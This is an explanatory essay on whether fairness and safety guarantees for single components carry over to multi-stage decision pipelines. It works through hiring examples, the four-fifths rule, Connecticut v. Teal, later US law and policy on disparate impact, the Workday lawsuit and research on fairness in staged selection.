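# Do safety and fairness guarantees for single components hold for a whole AI decision process?

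## When a guarantee about the parts holds for the whole

Many decisions about people pass through several steps, some automated and some human. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application before an officer reads it, and a welfare office runs a fraud model and sends the flagged files to an investigator. Each step is a component, whether it is a model, a fixed rule, a vendor's tool or a human judgment. The components a case passes through before the final outcome form a pipeline, and composition is the way they are joined. A property composes if the whole pipeline has it whenever every component does, perhaps in a weaker form that can be calculated in advance. Whether fairness and safety compose matters in practice because fairness assessments typically focus on a single model and its outputs, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public hiring service in Barcelona, points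 out.

A woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. A screening tool scores her résumé and advances it if the score clears a cut-off. A recruiter reads the remaining résumés and picks people to interview, and a manager chooses among them. Her chance of getting the job depends on all three steps, but an auditor who tests the tool examines only the first. The auditor can establish how often the tool advances women and men for the résumés and cut-off tested, but not whether the recruiter reads women's résumés differently, whether the manager's interviews narrow or widen a gap, or whether the employer moved the cut-off a month later.

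### Four properties

Selection-rate parity, also known as demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group gets a positive decision:

P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

The bar means "given that the applicant is". Exact equality is rare, so US practice uses the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the reference group's. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 signals adverse impact. The rule helps find disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group, whatever its intent. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the reference group is the one with the highest rate. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers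 are small. For example, when 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass a test, the ratio is exactly 0.80, but if one fewer woman passes, it drops to 0.60.

The commission plans to rescind the guidelines, according to a bulletin from the law firm Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), but they stay in effect until it completes the process. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is already at the White House for review. The commission cannot remove disparate impact itself, because it is in the statute.

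Equal opportunity compares only qualified people:

P(selected | woman, qualified) = P(selected | man, qualified)

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they thought selection-rate parity had two flaws. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job. A tool that selects exactly the qualified people has a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 and fails the four-fifths rule, yet it satisfies equal opportunity because it selects qualified men and women at the same rate. A tool that selects 30 qualified men and 30 unqualified women has a ratio of 1.00, even though it selects no qualified women. Equal opportunity is the better definition, but checking it requires knowing who was qualified, and employers rarely find out how the people they turned away would have done.

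Individual fairness drops groups altogether. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance D(u, v) between any two people u and v, which measures how different they are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. If p(u) is the probability that u gets a positive decision, then for every pair

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may differ in their chance of an interview by at most five percentage points. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance meets this condition, so the definition limits which selectors are allowed but doesn't determine which one to use. Nearly all the difficulty lies in specifying D, the distance measure. The researchers who proposed the definition wanted D to be public and open to revision, perhaps imposed by a regulator, and they conceded that justifying the assumption that such a measure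 is available was among the hardest parts of their framework.

A safety property means that a system never reaches any of a specified set of harmful states, given stated assumptions. For example, a hospital's ordering software might guarantee that no patient receives more than 4 grams of paracetamol in a day, assuming that nurses record every dose. If two departments each run such software without access to the other's records, each program can enforce the limit on the doses in its own records while the patient receives 8 grams in total.

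### How the steps join

The dose example fails because of how the two programs share a patient, and inspecting either program alone would not reveal the problem. How the parts are connected matters as much as how good each part is, and a few kinds of connection cover most real processes.

- Successive filters. Each step passes some cases on and drops the rest, as in the warehouse example. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, call this a filtering pipeline.
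- Competition for one slot. Several systems want the same person's attention and only one can have it. A web page has room for one advertisement, so an employer who bids on women and men alike may still reach fewer women if a grocery company outbids it for them. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that individually fair bidders can produce unfair results this way.
- Multiplied scores. A ranking system multiplies, say, a predicted relevance by a predicted quality. If each score runs 10% lower for one group, the product runs 19% lower, and a cut-off on the product can turn that into near-total exclusion.
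- Advice to a human. A tool recommends and a person decides. The person may override the recommendation, meaning depart from what it implies, and may do so more often for some people than for others.
- Group discussion. Several people, or several language models, exchange views before they settle on an answer, so that each one's judgment depends on what the others have already put forward.

Parity in each decision also doesn't guarantee parity overall when one success among several attempts is enough, as it mostly is for a student applying to many colleges. Dwork and Ilvento give an example with two groups whose members all count as equally qualified by the official measure. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance at each college. In group A, half have a 100% chance and half have 50%, so the average at each college is also 75%. After two applications, however, 93.75% of group B have at least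 one acceptance, against 87.5% of group A.

### Two filters at 0.85

The calculation is simplest when filters are applied one after another. Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply to an employer that uses a screening tool to narrow the pool, and a recruiter then chooses whom to interview from those who remain.

| Step | Men | Women | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advances | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 680 of 2,000 (34%) | 0.85 |
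| Recruiter selects | 400 of 800 (50%) | 289 of 680 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 289 of 2,000 (14.45%) | 0.7225 |

Both steps pass the four-fifths rule and the chain fails it, because 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. A third step at 0.85 would bring the ratio down to 0.61. To be sure of 0.80 at the end, an employer with two filters needs about 0.895 at each, and one with three filters about 0.929. (With pools this large, the gap at the first step is already nearly four standard errors wide, so the guidelines' exception for significant differences could apply to the tool on its own. The ratio is a convenient alarm and not a very sensitive one.)

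Because the ratios multiply, a process can also pass when one of its steps fails. A test with a ratio of 0.70 followed by a step at 1.20 gives 0.84 overall. US enforcement agencies call the rates of the whole process the "bottom line" and ordinarily don't pursue the individual components when those rates look acceptable. But the Supreme Court refused to accept an acceptable bottom line as a defence in a case about a promotion exam in Connecticut.

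This works only if the second ratio describes the people who reached the second step, because the chance of passing both filters is the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second *among those who passed the first*. Two ratios from the full pool put no useful limit on the ratio for the chain. Suppose a vendor tests the second filter on all 4,000 applicants and finds that it would pass 800 men and 680 women, which is again a ratio of 0.85. If the second filter measures the same thing as the first, the same people pass both, and the ratio for the chain stays at 0.85. But if the 680 women who would pass the second filter all failed the first, no woman passes both, and the ratio is zero if any men do.

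Bower and colleagues did the corresponding algebra for equal opportunity. If qualified minority applicants pass the first step at (1 + ε) times the majority's rate, and those who get through pass the second at (1 + δ) times the majority's rate, then their pass rate for the whole process is (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's. This holds only if "qualified" means qualified for the final job at both steps, which is harder to meet than it looks because whoever screens résumés may be judging something else.

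The order of the stages also matters. If only one or two minority applicants get interviews, a manager who hires all of them still cannot make the overall result fair. Retrieval systems, which fetch documents for a language model to use in its answer, have a similar limit. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that no later stage can recover a document that the first stage left out. However, the paper mainly argues that correcting one well-chosen component can be enough to make the final output fair, and that correcting every component separately does not guarantee a fair output.

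### A property that adds up

Differential privacy is an example of a property that composes well. It is a standard for releasing statistics from a database without revealing much about any one person. A release has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases that differ in a single person's record, no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11.

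If a data holder makes a second release from the same data, with fresh randomness and a loss of at most ε₂, the total loss is at most ε + ε₂. This is because the probability of a given pair of outputs is the product of two probabilities, so the factors multiply to e^ε × e^ε₂ and the exponents add. Ten releases with a loss of at most 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1.0. A data holder can therefore set a limit on the total loss in advance and allocate part of it to each release. The same approach works in the paracetamol example if someone allots 2 grams to each department beforehand.

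Selection-rate ratios multiply as neatly as privacy bounds do, but the two differ in scope. A privacy bound holds for every possible database and every possible output, so it still applies whatever happened at an earlier step. A selection-rate ratio is an average over a particular pool of people, and every filter changes the pool, so an auditor who knows the ratio for one pool knows very little about the ratio for the next.

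An individual fairness guarantee holds for the whole process in a weaker form if each step decides about an applicant without regard to who else is in the running. Suppose two applicants are at a distance of 0.05, so their chances of passing each step may differ by at most 0.05. If the first has a 0.80 chance at each of two steps and the second has a 0.75 chance, their chances of passing both are 0.64 and 0.5625. The gap of 0.0775 breaks the original limit, but the gap can never exceed 0.10, the sum of the limits for the two steps. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, compare this weakening to the way privacy losses accumulate. They also show that two fair steps can be arbitrarily unfair together once the second step's treatment of a person may depend on who else is left in the pool.

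Dwork and colleagues proved in 2011 that an individual fairness guarantee for one step still holds in full if the later step uses nothing about a person except the earlier step's output. A clerk who invites everyone marked "advance" meets this condition, but a recruiter who also reads the résumés, as recruiters normally do, does not.

Even when bounds on the parts combine into a valid bound on the whole, the result can be too loose to use. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) tests such a bound on synthetic four-stage chains modelled on software that writes literature reviews. The bound limits how far the output can deviate, measured as a distance from 0 to 1. The tighter of its two versions is 0.74 for retrieval, 0.84 for synthesis, 0.98 for organisation and 1.47 for writing. The writing bound is valid but rules nothing out, because the distance cannot exceed 1. The observed distance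 at that stage was 0.69.

### Auditing steps, outcomes and values

A component audit assesses one step on its own, usually the automated tool. An end-to-end audit follows cases through every step to the final outcome. The Barcelona audit, for instance, covers seven stages of recruitment, from automated processing to the employers' own decisions. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of components alone are not a safe basis for judging a system fair or unfair, because fair components can combine into an unfair system, and components that look unfair can, with care, be combined into a fair one.

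Both kinds of audit can miss choices made before anyone measured the system, such as what it predicts, where its thresholds sit, and whose errors count more. An audit of values examines those choices and who made them. A tool trained to predict whom past recruiters shortlisted differs from one trained to predict who did the job well, even if their selection-rate ratios are identical.

Choosing a threshold also requires a judgment. Suppose a score is an accurate probability that an applicant will succeed, and the employer advances only people above 0.80. That cut-off makes sense if advancing someone who fails is four times as bad as rejecting someone who would have succeeded, because at 0.80 the expected harm from the two errors is equal. If the errors are equally bad, the cut-off should be 0.50. Hardt and colleagues put these weights into a "loss function", a table of how bad each kind of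 mistake is, and their method finds the best predictor for whatever weights it is given. The weights themselves have to come from elsewhere, as does the decision about how to use a score. Under the US guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people by it.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan accept that evaluating a pipeline as a single unit would catch unfairness, but object that it gives little guidance on how to design each component and requires the whole process to stay fixed, when employers often need to change a later step such as pay. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.7225 at the end still needs records of how many people from each group entered and left each step to know where to intervene. In the United States, employers collect such data from applicants partly on the legal basis of the 1978 guidelines, but Seyfarth lists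 the guidelines' record-keeping provisions among the rules that the commission intends to rescind.

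## Connecticut's promotion exam and the law on steps and totals

In December 1978, the state of Connecticut gave a written exam to 329 people who wanted permanent posts as supervisors in its welfare department. Four of them, Winnie Teal, Rose Walker, Edith Latney and Grace Clark, were Black employees who had held the job provisionally for almost two years. They failed, and because passing was the first requirement for promotion, the state considered them no further. They sued in April 1979, arguing that the exam excluded Black candidates disproportionately and wasn't related to the job. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state made its promotions, and Black candidates were promoted at a higher rate than white ones. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a good overall result does not excuse a step that disproportionately excludes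 Black candidates.

### From 0.68 to 1.70

| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Later selection, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Whole process | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The middle row follows from the counts because the state promoted only people who had passed the exam. The ratios multiply as they did for the two filters at 0.85, but here the second ratio is far above 1.

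That second ratio was probably deliberate. The state chose among the candidates who passed by considering past work, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the court of appeals called an affirmative action programme, meant to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors. Connecticut disputed that label, and the Supreme Court didn't resolve the dispute. The state had also apparently tried to reduce the exam's disparate impact. Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower on average than white candidates, and it set the pass mark at 65, below the overall mean of 70.4. The exam still failed the four-fifths rule, and Connecticut didn't contest this.

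The exam result is much firmer evidence than the promotion total. At the white pass rate, 38 Black candidates would have passed instead of 26, and the gap between the two pass rates is about 3.8 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. If the 46 promotions had gone to the two groups in proportion to their numbers, Black candidates would have received about 7 instead of 11, a difference that could well be due to chance. Taken at face value, though, the total favored Black candidates. White candidates were promoted at only 0.59 times the Black candidates' rate, which would count as possible adverse impact on white candidates under the four-fifths rule.

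### The majority's case for judging each barrier

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. Justice William Brennan based the majority's argument on two words in that passage.

The first is "opportunities". A candidate who fails a compulsory exam loses the chance to compete for the post, regardless of what happens to those who pass. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact, an employer must show that a requirement with such an impact is related to the job. Brennan saw no reason to excuse an employer from that duty because it had corrected the imbalance at a later stage. He conceded that a neighbouring provision, which covers refusals to hire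 and discrimination in pay and conditions, might have supported looking only at the final result if it had stood alone.

The second is "individual". Connecticut had treated other Black candidates well, but Brennan thought this did not answer the complaint of the four who never reached the second step. He pointed to an earlier case about a company that refused to employ women with preschool children. Women made up 75 to 80 per cent of the people it hired for the job, but the policy still discriminated against the mothers it turned away. Connecticut replied that the company's rule had mentioned sex, while the state's exam was neutral on its face. Brennan accepted the distinction but said it made no difference to the person excluded.

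The justices rejected only the defence that the total made it unnecessary to justify the exam. They did not strike down the exam, and Connecticut could still win by showing that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs.

### Powell's objection

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that Title VII protects individuals but thought the majority had confused the statute's aim with the method of proof. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff offers no evidence about how the employer treated her in particular. She shows that the process rejected a disproportionate share of her group, and the court infers that she was probably one of the people wronged. If only one minority candidate had taken the exam, no such claim would be possible. Powell concluded that plaintiffs who rely on group figures for one step cannot stop the employer from answering with group figures for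 the whole process. Most of the lower courts that had directly addressed the question had reached the same conclusion.

Powell was right that group figures cannot prove harm to a particular person. Twenty-two Black candidates failed the exam, and about 10 would have failed at the white pass rate. Even if the exam wrongly excluded the other 12, we cannot tell from the figures whether Teal was one of them. But Powell's conclusion also depends on the premise that a favourable later step weakens the inference drawn from the earlier one. That premise is false, because the promotion of 11 people who passed is no evidence about why 22 others failed. The majority had the better argument on this point, since group figures can describe a single step as well as a whole process, and the possible harm in this case fell entirely on people who had left before the second step began.

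The dissent is stronger on what employers would do next. Powell predicted that they would drop tests, pay for expensive studies to justify them, or hire by quota. In the last footnote, he added that employers could instead stop using the exam as a separate hurdle and treat the score as one factor in a single overall decision. Then, even on the majority's reasoning, only the final decisions would count. Connecticut lost the case after promoting 11 Black candidates. With a single overall decision, it could have promoted only 6 Black candidates and 40 white candidates, which gives rates of 12.5% and 15.4% and a ratio of 0.81.

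The footnote matters for automated hiring because an employer can make the same change to a screening tool by calling its output advice. Whether the change has any effect in practice depends on how people use the output. A recruiter who receives 500 ranked applications and opens only the top 50 has applied a cut-off at rank 50, even if the software never rejects anyone.

### The agencies' bottom-line rule

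Connecticut also relied on the bottom-line provision of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies had agreed to overlook a bad component when the total was acceptable only "in usual circumstances", and they called this "administrative and prosecutorial discretion", meaning a choice about which cases to pursue.

The majority found nothing in the guidelines to defer to. The agencies had said that the guidelines did not settle the legal question, and that a person who lost a job because of one component could still go to court. In 1979 they added that the EEOC would keep investigating individual complaints even where the bottom line looked acceptable. The provision was therefore not a safe harbour for employers.

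The rule is a reasonable way to choose cases. An agency with few investigators can check one ratio per employer and examine the individual steps only when that ratio looks bad. But checking the total first misses the pattern in *Teal*, where two large disparities in opposite directions produced a total that looked acceptable for the group the first step disadvantaged.

The federal government split over the case in 1982. The Justice Department supported Connecticut, arguing that the state had not used the exam to discriminate because the exam had not denied Black candidates a disproportionate number of promotions. The EEOC declined to sign the department's brief.

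### What Congress required in 1991

*Teal* left open how precisely a plaintiff must identify the faulty step. The Supreme Court addressed this question in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The justices held that plaintiffs could not rely on such an imbalance alone and had to isolate the specific practice that caused it.

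Congress reversed part of that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute but still required plaintiffs to identify a particular practice. A case now has three stages. First, the plaintiff must show that the practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works as well and does less harm.

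At the first stage, courts examine components separately by default, but the Act has one exception. If the plaintiff can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as a single practice.

That default leaves a gap when small disparities add up, as they did with the two filters at 0.85. Take the same filters with a smaller pool of 400 men and 400 women:

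- The tool advances 160 men and 136 women, a ratio of 0.85. The gap is 1.8 standard errors.
- The recruiter picks 80 of those men and 58 of those women, again a ratio of 0.85. The gap is 1.3 standard errors.
- Over the whole process, 20% of men and 14.5% of women get through, a ratio of 0.725. The gap is 2.1 standard errors.

Statisticians conventionally require a gap of about two standard errors before they call it significant. Neither step reaches that threshold or breaks the four-fifths rule, but the whole process does both. The employer's records separate the steps, so on a straightforward reading the exception does not apply, and the plaintiff has to challenge two steps that each look acceptable. *Teal* doesn't help her, because the ruling only prevents an employer from using a good total as a defense, and a plaintiff who bases her claim on a bad total still has to satisfy the 1991 Act.

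### A model and a reviewer acting together

A hiring process is easy to separate into steps when software rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications. The software then works like Connecticut's exam, and a court can compare pass rates at that step. The steps are harder to separate when a recruiter reads every application with the software's score beside it.

Suppose the recruiter interviews nine in ten of those the tool recommends and almost none of the rest. She may be following the score, in which case any disparity in the tool carries over to the interviews. Or she may be reading the applications carefully and reaching the same view as the tool, in which case removing it would change nothing. The records of scores and decisions are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them how much of the final disparity the tool caused.

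An employer could measure the score's effect on the recruiter by hiding it from her for a random sample of applications, or by having her record a provisional decision before she sees it. If such evidence exists, the model and the recruiter are separable, and the plaintiff must prove her case against one or the other. If it doesn't, the plaintiff has a good argument for treating them as one practice. The statute leaves the courts to decide what "separable" means. In one sense the model is always separable, because anyone with access to it can rerun it on all the applicants and calculate its selection-rate ratio. In another sense, separating the model means isolating its effect on the person reading the score, which isn't always possible. The second sense seems the better reading, because the plaintiff must show what a practice causes, and a recommendation causes an outcome only through the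 person who acts on it.

The exception also gives employers reasons both for and against keeping detailed records. An employer with detailed logs can insist on a step-by-step analysis, but the logs may expose a step as bad as Connecticut's exam. Poor logs hide such a step but make it easier for a plaintiff to challenge the whole process, provided she can get the figures for it.

### The opinion of June 2026

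On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) rests on the claim that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. To prevent that, the office would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it sets three conditions.

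Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove that an equally effective alternative with less impact exists. From their first court filing onwards, they would also have to show that the particular practice, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity.

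Teal and her colleagues could have met the causation requirement because the exam's pass rates were public and came from a single step. An applicant rejected overnight by an automated system usually doesn't know which component was responsible or whether a person was involved, and the records that would show this belong to the employer and its vendor. The office defends its requirement partly on practical grounds, because an employer cannot justify a practice until someone has identified it. That argument is fair for vague complaints but weaker where the components are inseparable, since an employer can be asked to justify the process it chose to run. The opinion sets out the causation requirement without quoting the 1991 Act's exception.

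The Office of Legal Counsel also criticises the Uniform Guidelines for making employers trace a disparity in the overall result to its source, a burden it thinks belongs to the challenger. Much of the dispute over causation is about who must do this tracing, because many disparities will go untraced if the task falls to challengers, who don't have the data.

Connecticut would probably have won under the office's approach. Its exam would have been presumed job-related at the outset. And if disparate impact is only a way of detecting hidden intent, the bottom line becomes relevant again. Brennan accepted that a balanced result can help an employer rebut a charge of *intentional* discrimination. It would be hard to accuse a state of wanting to exclude Black candidates when it had lowered the pass mark to help them and then promoted them at a higher rate.

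The opinion does not bind federal courts, as SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, notes. The law firm Constangy likewise writes in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* that disparate impact remains a basis for claims unless Congress amends Title VII or the Supreme Court overrules its own decisions. On 1 July, a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. An employer that relied on the opinion and dropped its own checks could still lose to a private plaintiff.

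Its influence on federal agencies is more direct. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. According to Seyfarth, the EEOC has said it will rely on disparate impact as little as it can. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the 1964 Act's test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies just as well to software that scores résumés.

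The EEOC has split its planned rescission of the guidelines into two rules. Seyfarth reported in July that the rule removing the interpretive parts was listed at the final stage, while the rule removing the record-keeping duties was still at the proposal stage. As of early December 2026, no public report said that the commission had issued either rule. Removing the interpretive parts would presumably end the agencies' policy of overlooking a bad component when the total is acceptable. The *Teal* ruling would stand because an agency cannot rescind a Supreme Court decision.

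### Who answers for a vendor's component

Connecticut ran both steps of its promotion process itself, but many employers now buy the first step from a software company. A lawsuit in California is testing whether such a company can be liable if its software discriminates. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software. He is Black, over 40 and disabled, and alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

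Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, and a software vendor fits none of these neatly. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the case to continue on the theory that it acted as an *agent* of its customers. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance. On this theory the vendor is answerable for its component because of the component's role in the hiring process. An employer that outsources the component remains answerable too, because it is still part of the employer's own selection procedure.

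In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday objected that these people had applied to different employers for different jobs, with different outcomes. Lin thought they were alike in the way that mattered, because all had allegedly had to compete on unequal footing. Brennan reasoned similarly in *Teal*, treating the barrier itself as the injury and the final outcome as secondary. The June 2026 opinion does not cover the age claim, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address disparate impact under the separate age statute.

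In the latest reported ruling, also from June 2026, the court refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the suit now includes claims of disability discrimination and of breaches of California employment law. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called that position "odd", since it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings allow Mobley to try to prove that the software discriminates, but none of them decides whether it does.

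Proving it will be difficult because calculating the bottom line for even one employer requires records from both the employer and the tool's vendor. This problem did not arise in Connecticut, where one employer held both the exam results and the promotion list. A vendor can calculate how its tool scores applicants across many customers, but each customer may set its own cut-off and let its recruiters depart from the recommendations. The same model can therefore have a ratio of 0.95 at one company and 0.70 at another. The employers know whom they interviewed and hired, but may know little about how the tool produced the scores.

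## Hiring in stages, from interview to promotion

A firm that interviews, hires and promotes its own staff can keep full records of every decision, which avoids the problem of data split between a vendor and its customers. Its overall process can still be unfair even if every stage is fair. This depends mostly on who counts as qualified at each stage, and on whether later decisions about one person are affected by who else got through.

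### Why the factors multiply

Bower and colleagues needed only a few lines to prove that equal-opportunity factors multiply. Nobody gets a job without an interview, so for qualified applicants from a minority group

P(hired | qualified, minority) = P(interviewed | qualified, minority) × P(hired | interviewed, qualified, minority)

The same equation holds for the majority. Dividing the minority's equation by the majority's replaces each rate with the ratio of the minority's rate to the majority's. The ratio for the whole process is therefore the product of the ratios for the two stages.

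Their example is a firm with 100 applicants, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority, that interviews 20 people and hires 2. The same share of each group is qualified, and the firm selects only qualified people. If it treats both groups alike, it will on average interview 18 majority and 2 minority applicants and hire 1.8 and 0.2, respectively. The table shows what happens when it favours or disfavours the minority at one stage or both.

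| Minority's interview rate, relative to majority's | Minority's hiring rate, relative to majority's | Expected interviews (majority, minority) | Expected hires (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3, 0.7 | 1.8, 0.2 |

(The paper's formal definition only allows factors of at least 1 and below 2, which its own example ignores, but the arithmetic works for any positive factor.)

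A preference at the interview stage has the same effect on expected hires as an equal preference at the hiring stage. Bower and colleagues think this could matter for policy, since the public may accept a preference in interviews more readily than one in hiring. They add that a firm could get the same result by recruiting more minority applicants.

The numbers in the table are averages over many rounds, though. If a firm picks two people at random from 100 equally suitable applicants, 10 of them from the minority, it hires no minority applicant about 81% of the time, so an auditor would need records of many rounds to tell a fair firm from an unfair one.

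### Good résumés and good employees

In the proof, "qualified" has to mean qualified for the job at both stages, but whoever decides on interviews sees only résumés. Bower and colleagues call this part of their proof "a bit troublesome", since some people could do the job well but have a bad résumé, perhaps because nobody showed them how to write one.

A small example shows how the result fails. Among a firm's applicants, 100 men and 100 women could do the job well. The screener interviews half of the people with good résumés, regardless of sex, and nobody else. The manager recognises ability perfectly and hires half of the capable people she meets, regardless of sex.

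| Applicants who could do the job | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| With a good résumé | 80 | 40 |
| Interviewed | 40 | 20 |
| Hired | 20 | 10 |

A capable man has a 20% chance of getting the job, while a capable woman has a 10% chance. Yet the screener gives men and women with good résumés the same 50% chance, and the manager gives capable men and women the same 50% chance. An auditor who used each stage's own definition of "qualified" would therefore record a factor of 1.00 for each stage and wrongly predict 1.00 for the whole process.

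Bower and colleagues would like the interview rate for people with good résumés to be as close as possible to the rate for people who could do the job. In the example, the first rate is 1.25 times the second for men and 2.5 times for women. For equal opportunity, it is enough for this ratio to be the same for both groups, so that résumés understate the ability of capable men and capable women equally. This is more realistic, but a firm can't easily check it because it learns little about the capable people it didn't interview.

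Automated screening adds new ways for résumés to give a false picture of applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models screening applications tend to favour text they wrote themselves, even when the candidate's information is the same. Applicants who write their own résumés or use a different model would then look less qualified than they are. If one group uses the screener's model less often than another, a screener that is fair to applicants with "good" résumés will still be unfair to capable applicants in that group.

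The procedure in which a firm uses its screening model also affects which applicants advance. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two procedures on 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs. In one, a model judged each pair in a single call. In the other, an AI agent for the employer and another for the candidate exchanged evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, 33.3% of applications advanced under the single call and 39.3% under the two-agent procedure. The two-agent procedure also rejected some applications that the single call had advanced, and no cut-off on the single-call score reproduced the set of applications that the two-agent procedure consistently selected. A firm that changes the procedure but keeps the model therefore can't rely on its old audit.

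Tests of job skills can also be unfair, because they may measure one group less precisely. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) considers two equally skilled groups, one with noisier test results. If the firm has to test both groups equally often and judge the results by one standard, it hires more unsuitable people from the noisier group, and more of that group's hires later lose their jobs. The paper proposes testing each candidate until the evidence is strong enough. That can equalise the rate of bad hires, but capable people from the noisier group still face more rejections unless the firm also becomes slower to give up on a candidate.

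### Fair at every stage, or only at the end

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, reached a result that seems to contradict all this. They proved that a process that is fair at every stage is fair overall. They call a process locally fair if, at each stage,

P(passes this stage | passed the previous one, woman) = P(passes this stage | passed the previous one, man)

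and globally fair if women and men have the same chance of passing all the stages. Local fairness implies global fairness because the overall rate is the product of the stage rates, and equal factors give equal products.

That version is for selection-rate parity. For equal opportunity, Emelianov and colleagues apply every condition only to good candidates, defined at every stage as those the firm would want in its *final* selection. By this standard the screener in the résumé example is not locally fair, since it interviews 40% of capable men and 20% of capable women. The two papers' mathematical results are therefore consistent, but Emelianov and colleagues include in their definition what Bower and colleagues had to state as an assumption. Emelianov and colleagues also require exact equality at each stage, so the ratio between the groups' rates remains 1 when the stages are combined, whereas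 two filters with ratios of 0.85 give a combined ratio of about 0.72, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

A process can be globally fair without being fair at each stage. It can reject one group disproportionately at the interview stage and compensate when it hires. In the paper's experiments, the most precise globally fair selection sometimes had a gap of 60 percentage points between the groups' first-stage pass rates, compared with 25 points in the case Connecticut lost.

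An employer who insists on fairness at each stage may have to accept worse hires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group would do the job well. Résumés show exactly which men would do well but don't help distinguish among the women. An interview shows whether an applicant of either sex would do well. The firm can hold 60 interviews and must hire 20 men and 20 women.

If only the final result has to be equal, the firm interviews 20 men with good résumés and 40 women. It can expect to find 20 capable women among the 40, so all 40 hires are good. If it has to interview men and women at the same rate, it interviews 30 of each and can expect to find only 15 capable women, so it fills the other five places with women who will do the job badly. Precision, the share of hires who turn out well, drops from 100% to 87.5%. Equal interview rates also leave capable women worse off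 than capable men, since 15 of the 50 capable women get jobs, compared with 20 of the 50 capable men.

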